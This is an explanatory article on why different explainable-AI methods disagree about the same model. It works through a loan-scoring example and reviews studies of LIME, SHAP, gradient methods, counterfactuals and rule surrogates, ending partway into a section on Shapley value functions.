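# Why explanations of the same AI model disagree: feature importance, counterfactuals and global decision rules

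## Three kinds of explanation for one refused loan

Explainable artificial intelligence studies methods for helping people understand why a machine learning model produces its outputs. A machine learning model is a formula or program that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. It takes inputs called features, such as a person's income or age, and returns an output such as a probability or a decision. Banks use such models to decide on credit, and hospitals use them to predict which patients will need admission. Many are black-box models, meaning that nobody can tell from a model's internal parts how it gets from input to output, so people study it by feeding in inputs and recording the outputs. Even small models can be opaque. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built a modest neural network with 941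 adjustable weights to predict law students' first-year grades from three features.

Methods for explaining such models mostly fall into three kinds. Feature importance methods, also called feature attribution, score each feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. Counterfactual explanations describe a changed version of the input that would receive a different decision. Global decision rules approximate the whole model with a few if-then statements or a small decision tree. Applied to the same model, the three kinds often point to different features, as do different methods of the same kind. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how this happens.

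### The loan model

A lender scores applicants on two features, income (a) and savings (b), both in units of €10,000. The score is 2a + b, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 10. One applicant has an income of €30,000 and savings of €20,000, written (3, 2). The applicant's score is 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, so the lender refuses the loan.

A formula this short needs no special method to explain it, since the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. But suppose the lender keeps the formula secret, and an analyst can only submit applications and read the results. Any explanation the analyst works out is then post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model is trained. The alternative is a model that people can read directly.

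To give the two features importance scores, the analyst compares the refused applicant with a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. Here the baseline is an approved applicant with an income of €40,000 and savings of €30,000, or (4, 3), who scores 11. The refused applicant's income is one unit lower and counts double, so income receives −2. Savings are also one unit lower but count once, so they receive −1. The two importance scores add up to −3, the difference between the refused applicant's score of 8 and the baseline's 11.

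Lundberg and Lee use the same arithmetic in the paper that introduced SHAP, a family of importance methods. They show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value. The loan example uses a single approved applicant in place of the average. Scores of this type divide a known total among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, therefore treats attribution as a narrow problem within the wider field of explanation, which also includes counterfactuals and rules.

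A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who earns £30,000, is turned down for a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. For the applicant at (3, 2) there are two simple counterfactuals. Raising income to €40,000 with the same savings would give a score of 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and raising savings to €40,000 with the same income would give 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. The lender would approve the loan in either case. Methods for finding counterfactuals usually search for the ones closest to the original input.

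Counterfactual explanations describe the model, not the applicant's life. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that anyone with access to a system can check such an explanation directly by changing the inputs and observing the output. The check does not reveal cause and effect outside the system, such as whether a person who earned more would also save more. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) calls these explanations "contrastive" to distinguish them from counterfactuals in the stricter sense of causal theory.

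The analyst's last explanation is a global rule that approves applicants with an income of at least €40,000. To test how well the rule approximates the model, the analyst runs both on six applicants.

| Income, savings (€10,000) | Score | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | refuse | refuse |
| (3, 2) | 8 | refuse | refuse |
| (3, 5) | 11 | approve | refuse |
| (4, 3) | 11 | approve | approve |
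| (5, 4) | 14 | approve | approve |
| (3, 3) | 9 | refuse | refuse |

The rule matches the model on five of the six applicants. It fails on (3, 5), an applicant with a modest income and large savings. The rule is a surrogate model, which is a simple model fitted to the predictions of a more complex one. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models give the same output, here five sixths, or 83%.

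Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares the lender's decisions with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. A surrogate can copy a bad model very faithfully. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik measured both fidelity and accuracy in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. On a set of heart-disease records, their neural network classified 84.5% of new cases correctly, and the decision tree extracted from it classified 81.8% correctly. The tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases. Across four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

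These figures are high, but an average over many cases does not show where the errors are. In the loan example, they occur in the cases that matter most to the refused applicant. The model would approve someone with an income of €30,000 and savings of €40,000, but the rule predicts a refusal, so a person who relied on the rule would wrongly conclude that saving more could not help.

### What each kind answers

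Importance scores show what drove the model's score, relative to some baseline. Counterfactuals show what would change the decision, and a global rule describes how the model behaves overall. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate part of this distinction with another loan example. They answer "Why was Alice refused?" by saying that her income is $20,000, and "Why was she not accepted?" by saying that an income of $35,000 would have made her eligible.

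The three explanations answer different questions, so they can differ and all be acceptable. Income's importance score was twice that of savings. The counterfactuals show that either more income or more savings alone would have been enough for approval. The global decision rule does not include savings.

Treating importance scores as advice is an easy mistake. The scores −2 and −1 do not depend on the lender's threshold. If the lender lowered the threshold from 10 to 9, the scores would stay the same, but the applicant would need only €10,000 of extra savings instead of €20,000. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the general point with the example of a person who is refused credit and learns that income and loan amount were the two most important features. The person still does not know whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing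 both would fail.

They also construct a case in which the most important feature has no influence on the decision. A system has three yes-or-no features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, and computes the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃. It decides "yes" at a score of 1 or more. When all three features are present, the score is 22. Each feature's importance is its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. The values are 6 each for A₁ and A₂ and 10 for A₃. But A₃ raises the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is enough for a "yes" without it, so removing A₃ never changes the decision. The only counterfactual explanation is that removing A₁ and A₂ together would change the decision to "no". Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in importance methods, whose designers set out to explain scores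 rather than decisions.

### Form and scope

A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global one concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. Importance scores and counterfactuals are usually local and rules usually global, as in the loan example, but this is only a habit. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods by the form of the explanation and records separately whether each is local or global. It lists SHAP as both. Among the rule methods, it lists some as global and one, LORE, as local.

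The loan model also allows these other combinations. A local rule for the refused applicant would be to refuse anyone whose income and savings are each at most €30,000. The highest score anyone in that group can reach is 9, so the rule is correct for everyone it covers, but it doesn't apply to anyone else. Averaging the local importance scores of all six applicants, with signs ignored and (4, 3) still as the baseline, gives a global importance of 2 for income and 1 for savings. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise describes using local scores to show which features matter globally.

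Global counterfactuals also exist, but they are rarer. Amgoud and Cooper use a toy classifier that chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity, and chooses the beach whenever the day is hot. The statement "Had it not been hot, the choice would not have been the beach" is then true of every case in which the classifier chooses the beach.

A surrogate can also be global or local. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish a global surrogate, which approximates the black box across all the training data, from a local surrogate, which approximates it only near one input. The best-known local surrogate is LIME, which fits a simple weighted linear model to the black box around that input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that features that matter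 globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. This is true of the lender's decisions, even though the same formula applies to everyone. Savings settle the decision for an applicant with an income of €30,000 but are irrelevant for one with an income of €50,000, who scores 10 before savings are added.

### Three lines of research

The three kinds of explanation come from different decades and largely from different groups of people. Rule extraction is the oldest. By the early 1990s neural networks were outperforming more readable models on many tasks, and researchers wanted to extract rules from the networks. The topic soon had its own review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Craven and Shavlik contributed a method that treats the network purely as a black box to be queried, so it places no conditions on how the network was built. They hoped that readable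 trees would give designers and users confidence in a system, and that scientists might use the trees to find relationships nobody had noticed in the data.

Importance scores had several forerunners but became popular with LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, or a whole model, before acting on it. In one of their examples, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Lundberg and Lee then showed that six existing methods, including LIME, shared one mathematical form, and proposed SHAP as the version with the best theoretical properties.

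Counterfactuals have two origins. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trace the idea of explaining a system's decisions this way to a 2014 article by Martens and Provost in an information systems journal, about which words would have to be removed from a document for a classifier to label it differently. Wachter and colleagues came to the idea through a legal dispute over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that it creates no binding right to one, and that companies would resist disclosing their algorithms anyway. A counterfactual can help a person understand a decision, contest it or obtain a better one next time without disclosing the algorithm.

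The groups had such different purposes that they had little reason to compare results. Wachter and colleagues observed that machine learning researchers mostly wanted to debug models and give programmers usable approximations of them, while legal scholars wanted to know the logic of a decision to judge whether it was lawful. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that each scientific community gave the word "explanation" its own meaning. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give another reason: importance scores and counterfactuals are different kinds of output, and researchers generate them in different ways. Researchers are still trying to bring the kinds of explanation together. *XALIGN* (2026), for example, is a visual tool that shows rules and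 importance scores for the same model in one coordinated view.

### Disagreement between kinds and within a kind

Mothilal and colleagues compared feature rankings from LIME and SHAP with rankings they derived from two counterfactual methods. On three standard data sets about income and credit, they found that the LIME and SHAP rankings often differed from the counterfactual ones. LIME and SHAP also disagreed with each other on many features, as did the two counterfactual methods.

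An importance score and a counterfactual may point to different features because they answer different questions, as they do for the refused applicant. That doesn't explain why two importance methods rank the features of the same prediction differently, since both are supposed to report what drove the score. Researchers call conflicts between methods the disagreement problem, and some define it to exclude conflicts between explanations that answer different questions. *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, compares local explanations only with other local ones, and single-feature scores only with other single-feature scores, on the grounds that other kinds of explanation describe different aspects of a model.

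Explanations of the same kind can disagree without anyone having made a mistake, and the loan model produces such disagreements for all three kinds. For example, the rule "approve if savings are at least €30,000" is right about five of the six applicants and wrong only about (3, 3), whom the model refuses. Its fidelity is therefore 83%, the same as the income rule's, but the two rules share no features. An analyst who looked only at fidelity would have no reason to prefer either rule.

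Which counterfactual is closest to the applicant depends on how distance is measured. In euros, the income counterfactual is closer, because it requires €10,000 more income, while the savings counterfactual requires €20,000 more savings. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies from person to person. Among the six applicants, this is €5,000 for income and €10,000 for savings. Both counterfactuals are then two deviations away, so a method that returns only the closest one could return either.

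Importance scores similarly depend on the baseline. Suppose the analyst replaces the approved applicant with the average of all six, who has an income of about €33,300 and savings of €30,000 and scores 9.67. The refused applicant's income is now slightly below the baseline, so the score for income shrinks from −2 to −0.67. The score for savings stays at −1. The two still add up to the gap of −1.67, but savings have replaced income as the main reason for the refusal.

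## Six feature importance methods on the same models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which appeared online in February 2022 and in a journal in 2024. They applied six popular feature importance methods to the same predictions of the same models and measured how well the scores matched. The methods disagreed on tables, text and images, but the amount of disagreement varied widely, and a few pairs of methods agreed closely. Knowing what each method computes helps explain why.

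### How the six methods work

Four of the methods use the model's gradient, so they work only on models that have one, such as neural networks. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model.

The plain gradient is the simplest of the six. For a model f and an input x, the score of feature i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. For the loan model, which computes 2a + b, the gradient is 2 for income and 1 for savings for every applicant.

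In image classifiers, gradients are often noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, altered a photograph so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the network still classified it correctly. The partial derivatives for a single pixel nevertheless swung sharply along the way. Their remedy is to make n copies of the input, add random noise ε to each, and average the gradients:

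(1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

When testing SmoothGrad on photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of each photograph changed little. They judged this by eye because there was no correct answer to compare the resulting pictures with.

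Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, giving xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model this is the weight times the value, which is what the feature adds to the total. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a feature with a value of zero always scores zero, so if the software codes black as 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Integrated Gradients deals with another weakness of the gradient. A feature may have raised the output a great deal and then stopped having any effect, in which case its gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed drawing a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averaging the gradient along the line, and multiplying by the distance the feature has moved:

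(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input x and at the baseline x′. In practice the method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input. For text it deletes random words, and for images it greys out random patches. For tables, the standard software draws new values for the features using statistics from the training data. LIME then runs the black box on every copy z and fits a linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

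Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, so π gives nearby copies more weight. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features in the linear model g to keep it readable. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

KernelSHAP is a way of estimating Shapley values, and it too fits a weighted linear model to altered copies. In each copy a feature is either present, with its own value, or absent, with a value from the baseline in its place. (There are several ways to fill in absent features, and the choice can change the scores.) The main difference from LIME is in the weights. A copy with s of M features present receives the weight

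(M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With seven features, a copy that has one or six of them present gets a weight of 1/7. The weight drops to 1/35 for two or five features and to 1/70 for three or four. LIME's weights keep falling as a copy moves away from the original, whereas KernelSHAP's rise again when almost everything is missing. The copies with all features or none have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the black box exactly at both ends. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the coefficients equal to Shapley values. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and do not.

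### A small function on which the methods disagree

The example model, f(x, z) = min(x, 1) + 0.1z, has two features. The output rises with x until x reaches 1, after which x has no further effect, while z always has a small effect. Sundararajan and colleagues use the first term, written in a different form, to show how gradients can miss an important feature. At the input (2, 2), the output is 1.2.

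| Method | Score for x | Score for z | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.1 | z |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.2 | z |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | z |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.1 | x |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | x |
| KernelSHAP, absent features set to 0 | 1 | 0.2 | x |
| Linear fit, x sampled from 0 to 4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | x |
| Linear fit, x sampled from 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 0.1 | z |

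At (2, 2), a tiny change in x doesn't affect the output, so x has a gradient of 0 and z ranks higher. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The gradient for x is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. The score for z is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the two scores add up to the full output of 1.2.

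The last two rows use a simplified version of LIME that gives every sample the same weight. When x is sampled evenly between 0 and 4, the slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of x and min(x, 1) divided by the variance of x, which is 0.208/1.333, or about 0.16. This ranks x above z, which has a slope of 0.1. When x is sampled only between 1.5 and 2.5, min(x, 1) is always 1, so the slope for x is 0 and z ranks above x. The two rows differ only in the size of the neighbourhood, yet the order of the features is reversed. The kernel width has a similar effect in LIME itself.

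SmoothGrad also depends on the neighbourhood. The gradient for x is 1 at noisy copies where x is below 1 and 0 at the rest, so the score for x is the probability that a noisy copy has x below 1. That probability is 2% when σ is 0.5 and 16% when σ is 1. The two features swap places in the ranking when σ is about 0.78.

Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP agree here because the function is a sum of separate terms for x and z. They can differ when features act together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between the two points, x₁ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values split the score equally because neither feature raises the output on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result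 to the other is "somewhat subjective".

### How the experiment measured agreement

Krishna and colleagues used two tables of data about people, a set of news articles, and a set of photographs. The first table, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features, including age and number of prior crimes. It is named after a commercial program that judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The models had to predict whether that program would rate a defendant as high or low risk. The second table, German Credit, describes borrowers with 20 features and labels each one as a good or bad risk.

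The researchers trained four models on each table: a logistic regression, a random forest, a set of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network with three hidden layers. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on all four models. The tree models have no useful gradient, so they ran the other four methods only on the logistic regression and the neural network. The explanations covered 1,198 defendants and 200 borrowers.

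For text, they trained a recurrent neural network to sort AG News articles into four categories and explained 7,600 of its predictions. For images, they used ResNet-18, an existing network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and explained its predictions for 1,449 photographs from another collection, PASCAL VOC.

Several of the methods rely on random samples, so two methods could disagree merely because one used too few. To guard against this, the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing noticeably, which took 2,000 samples on the tabular data.

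They then compared the explanations using six measures, based on interviews with data scientists about what counts as disagreement. None of the measures compares the size of the scores, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are in different units. Four use the k features with the largest absolute scores, and the other two use any set of features the user chooses.

An invented loan refusal shows how the measures differ. One method scores income −4, loan length −3, age +2 and savings −1. The other scores income −4, loan length +3, savings −2 and age +1. With k = 4, the measures give these results.

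| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.75 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.80 |
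| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two explanations therefore agree perfectly or hardly at all, depending on the measure. Rank agreement is especially strict. If one method puts an extra feature at the top and the rest move down one place, rank agreement falls to zero even though the lists are nearly identical. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version that gives partial credit for near misses and found somewhat less disagreement.

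### Results on tables, text and images

The six methods form 15 pairs. For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of those pairs had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement looked better, partly because COMPAS has only seven features. The researchers compared the top five, and any two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6 and would average 0.71 for random rankings.

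On every measure and model, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and both methods in the first pair disagreed with both in the second.

German Credit showed similar patterns and sometimes stronger disagreement. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the disagreement was stronger because German Credit has more features, which can be ranked in more ways, but when they added tables with up to 128 features, overall disagreement did not rise dramatically. They also found that the methods disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on logistic regression, and suspect that complex models are harder to approximate. Neither network was very accurate, with 73% accuracy on COMPAS and 64% on German Credit.

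Later studies of credit data have found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement. The case studies for *XALIGN* compared LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the structure of tree models. On German Credit, the methods showed similar patterns for loan length, loan amount and checking account status. Elsewhere, they sometimes disagreed on the size, or even the sign, of the score for the same range of a feature's values. *XALIGN* attributes such conflicts to regions where the model's decision boundary curves, features interact or data are scarce.

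*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a combination of several credit-risk models, using importance scores from 100 predictions. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features. They ordered 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features the same way, but with so few features, that agreement is not statistically distinguishable from chance. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The models in the combination largely agreed about which features mattered, so the choice of explanation method made more difference here than the choice of model.

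Disagreement was stronger on news text, where each word is a feature. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement, the share of these words that two methods put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random rankings of 44 words would average about 0.02, so most pairs did little better than chance. The network classified 91% of articles correctly, so a weak model cannot be the whole explanation. The gradient methods agreed better with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP. The plain gradient and gradient times input, which had disagreed on tabular data, shared 61% of their top words. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

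The photographs produced both the best and the worst agreement in the study. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each picture, such as the outline of an object. Their rank correlation was 0.90, and they shared 95% of their top regions. The gradient methods scored individual pixels. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, effectively zero, and the correlations for other pairs of gradient methods were about as low.

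Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on whether a method scores regions or pixels, but their experiment can't settle this because no method scored both. Regions are easier to rank consistently because a photograph has far fewer of them than pixels. But LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, are also more alike in design than Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

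### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

Two of the researchers soon proposed an explanation for these patterns in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022). The paper showed that all six methods fit a linear model to the black box over some neighbourhood of altered inputs, minimising a measure of error called a loss. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and the loss they use.

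| Method | Neighbourhood of the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus normally distributed noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normally distributed noise | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
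| LIME | Input with random features set to zero, weighted towards the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Input with random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The table, which assumes a baseline of zero, shows why some pairs of methods agreed on COMPAS and German Credit. SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient when the noise shrinks to zero, and Integrated Gradients becomes gradient times input when the line shrinks to a point at the input. How closely the two methods in each pair agree depends on how much the model bends within the larger neighbourhood. For min(x, 1) + 0.1z, the model bends halfway along the line, so gradient times input and Integrated Gradients disagree about x. A linear model doesn't bend, so the two methods in each pair give identical scores.

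The two groups of methods differ even on a linear model. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the model's weights, while the other four methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Suppose a model scores loan applicants as 2 × income + savings, with both measured in units of €10,000, and an applicant has an income of €10,000 and savings of €50,000. The gradient is 2 for income and 1 for savings, which ranks income higher. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP all give 2 for income and 5 for savings, which ranks savings higher. Much of the disagreement between the two groups could therefore arise even if the model were linear.

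The better of the two measures depends on what the reader wants to know. For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend methods that return the weights, because they think an explanation of a linear model should reproduce the model. Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying by the input makes sense if importance means a feature's contribution to the total score.

The choice of loss can matter less than the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues show that if a variant of LIME adds normally distributed noise to the input and fits a line to the outputs, its scores approach those of SmoothGrad as the number of samples grows, even though only SmoothGrad uses gradients. A neighbourhood in which features are either present or absent can hide much of a function's behaviour. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that switches x between those values finds no effect, although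 the gradient at x = 1 is −π.

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Suppose no linear model can match the black box everywhere, and let d be the smallest maximum error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. Then any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood has a maximum error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation does worst and use the straight line to that input as the new neighbourhood.

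In the earlier example, neither linear fit is better in both neighbourhoods. The narrow fit, 1 + 0.1z, is exactly right when x is between 1.5 and 2.5 but off by 1 when x is 0. The wide fit is off by 0.125 at the input, but its mean squared error across the range from 0 to 4 is 0.035, compared with 0.083 for the narrow fit.

The theorem only guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, and it might be one that nobody cares about. An experiment by Han and colleagues is more informative because both its neighbourhoods are commonly used to test explanations. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, such as its health spending, and explained 100 predictions. They then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important, which should hardly have changed the prediction if the method was right.

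When the researchers altered features by setting them to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The same pattern held for other models and for a home-loan dataset, so which methods did best depended on how the researchers chose to alter the features.

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone has specified the neighbourhood. Few users of these methods do so. A bank needs a narrow neighbourhood to tell an applicant about small changes in income, but a much wider one to compare the applicant with a typical customer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reaches a similar view from a broader set of methods. It traces many disagreements to five choices that users rarely see, including the baseline, the value function and the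 neighbourhood, and argues that researchers should report them along with the scores.

Even with a known neighbourhood, a local explanation may reveal little about the rest of the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a person learns about a model from an explanation beyond what the prediction already revealed. It finds that common methods are uninformative without assumptions about how simple or stable the model is. For example, a gradient of 0 for x at (2, 2) is compatible both with a model in which x never matters and with one whose output drops sharply when x falls to 1.9.

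### Running LIME and KernelSHAP again

LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so running either method twice on the same input gives slightly different scores. A difference between two explanations means little if it is no larger than this variation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the variation and compared it with the disagreement that comes from how a data set records a feature.

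Patel trained a random forest on records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Patel then explained the predictions for 120 people several times with each method, using 1,500 samples per explanation for KernelSHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Between two runs, age's share of the total score typically changed by 0.09 percentage points with KernelSHAP and 0.44 with LIME. The typical rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Both are far above the correlations that Krishna and colleagues found between many pairs of methods, so random sampling is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between methods.

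Patel then grouped ages into bins and, without retraining the model, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their bin, as a company might if it stored ages in bands. Some versions used bins of equal width, and others had roughly equal numbers of people in each bin. With three bins of equal width, everyone under about 41 became 29. The table shows how far the score for age moved, as a multiple of the variation between runs of the same method.

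| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME | Predictions that changed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's score for age moved by more than its own variation in all six cases, but LIME's did so in only two. A value below 1 means that someone who ran LIME once on the binned version and once on the unbinned version could not have told the effect of binning from chance. Such a value can still reflect a real effect, because Patel used the same random samples for both versions.

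The model's predictions barely changed. Depending on the bins, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their KernelSHAP score for age changed by an amount larger than 95% of the differences between repeated runs. Checking that a model is still accurate after its data changes therefore does not show that its explanations have stayed the same.

The rankings were much more stable than the scores. The typical rank correlation between the binned and unbinned explanations was never below 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Most of the measures that Krishna and colleagues used depend on rankings, so those measures would have shown almost none of this effect. Someone reading only the top three features would miss it too, but the two explanations would give different answers about how much age counted.

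Patel offers three possible reasons why KernelSHAP reacted more strongly than LIME. First, KernelSHAP's scores must add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, so when the prediction changes, some of the scores must change too. In LIME's linear model, the constant term can change instead. Second, binning turns the effect of age into a series of steps, and a straight line fitted across several steps may smooth them out. Third, LIME's larger random variation may hide a real effect. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities, and it covered only one feature, one model and one data set.

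Patel proved that running KernelSHAP on the binned version is exactly equivalent to running it on the original model with ages rounded, both for the person being explained and for the people in the baseline. The input therefore changed, and the explanation from a method that tracks the model closely should change too, so KernelSHAP's stronger reaction doesn't show that it is less reliable.

The standard LIME software also divides every continuous feature into four bins by default before it fits the linear model, so Patel had to switch this setting off to study the effect of binning. The linear model explained about 62% of the variation in the black box's outputs with the setting on, and 55% with it off. Two analysts reporting LIME scores for the same prediction may therefore be describing different versions of the same feature.

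## One Shapley formula with different ways of removing a feature

Two versions of SHAP can give different scores for the same prediction, even when both compute Shapley values exactly. The Shapley formula requires the model's output when some features are missing, but most models need a value for every feature. Whoever computes the scores must therefore choose what to substitute for the missing values, and the scores depend on that choice.

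### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In feature attribution, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. A value function v gives the model's output v(S) for any set S of known features. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

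The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the output once the features in S are in place. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. With two features there are only two orders, so the formula for feature 1 reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

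Here v(∅) is the output when every feature is missing. Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with all features minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

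The proof builds every value function out of simple games. In each one, the payoff is 1 if all the players in a particular group are present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to players outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency give equal shares to those inside it. Linearity then fixes the scores for every other game.

This uniqueness is one of the main arguments for SHAP, but the axioms apply to the value function v, which can be derived from the model f in many ways. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the results differ so much that the uniqueness proof is "meaningless" as a reason to trust any one of them.

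### Three value functions

Most versions of SHAP use one of three value functions. In the formulas below, x is the input being explained, X is a random case from the data, and "rest" stands for the features outside S.

| Value function | Formula for v(S) | What replaces the missing features |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | Values from a background sample, whatever the known features are |
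| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Values from cases that match the known features |
| Single baseline | f(x_S, b_rest) | Values from one fixed input b |

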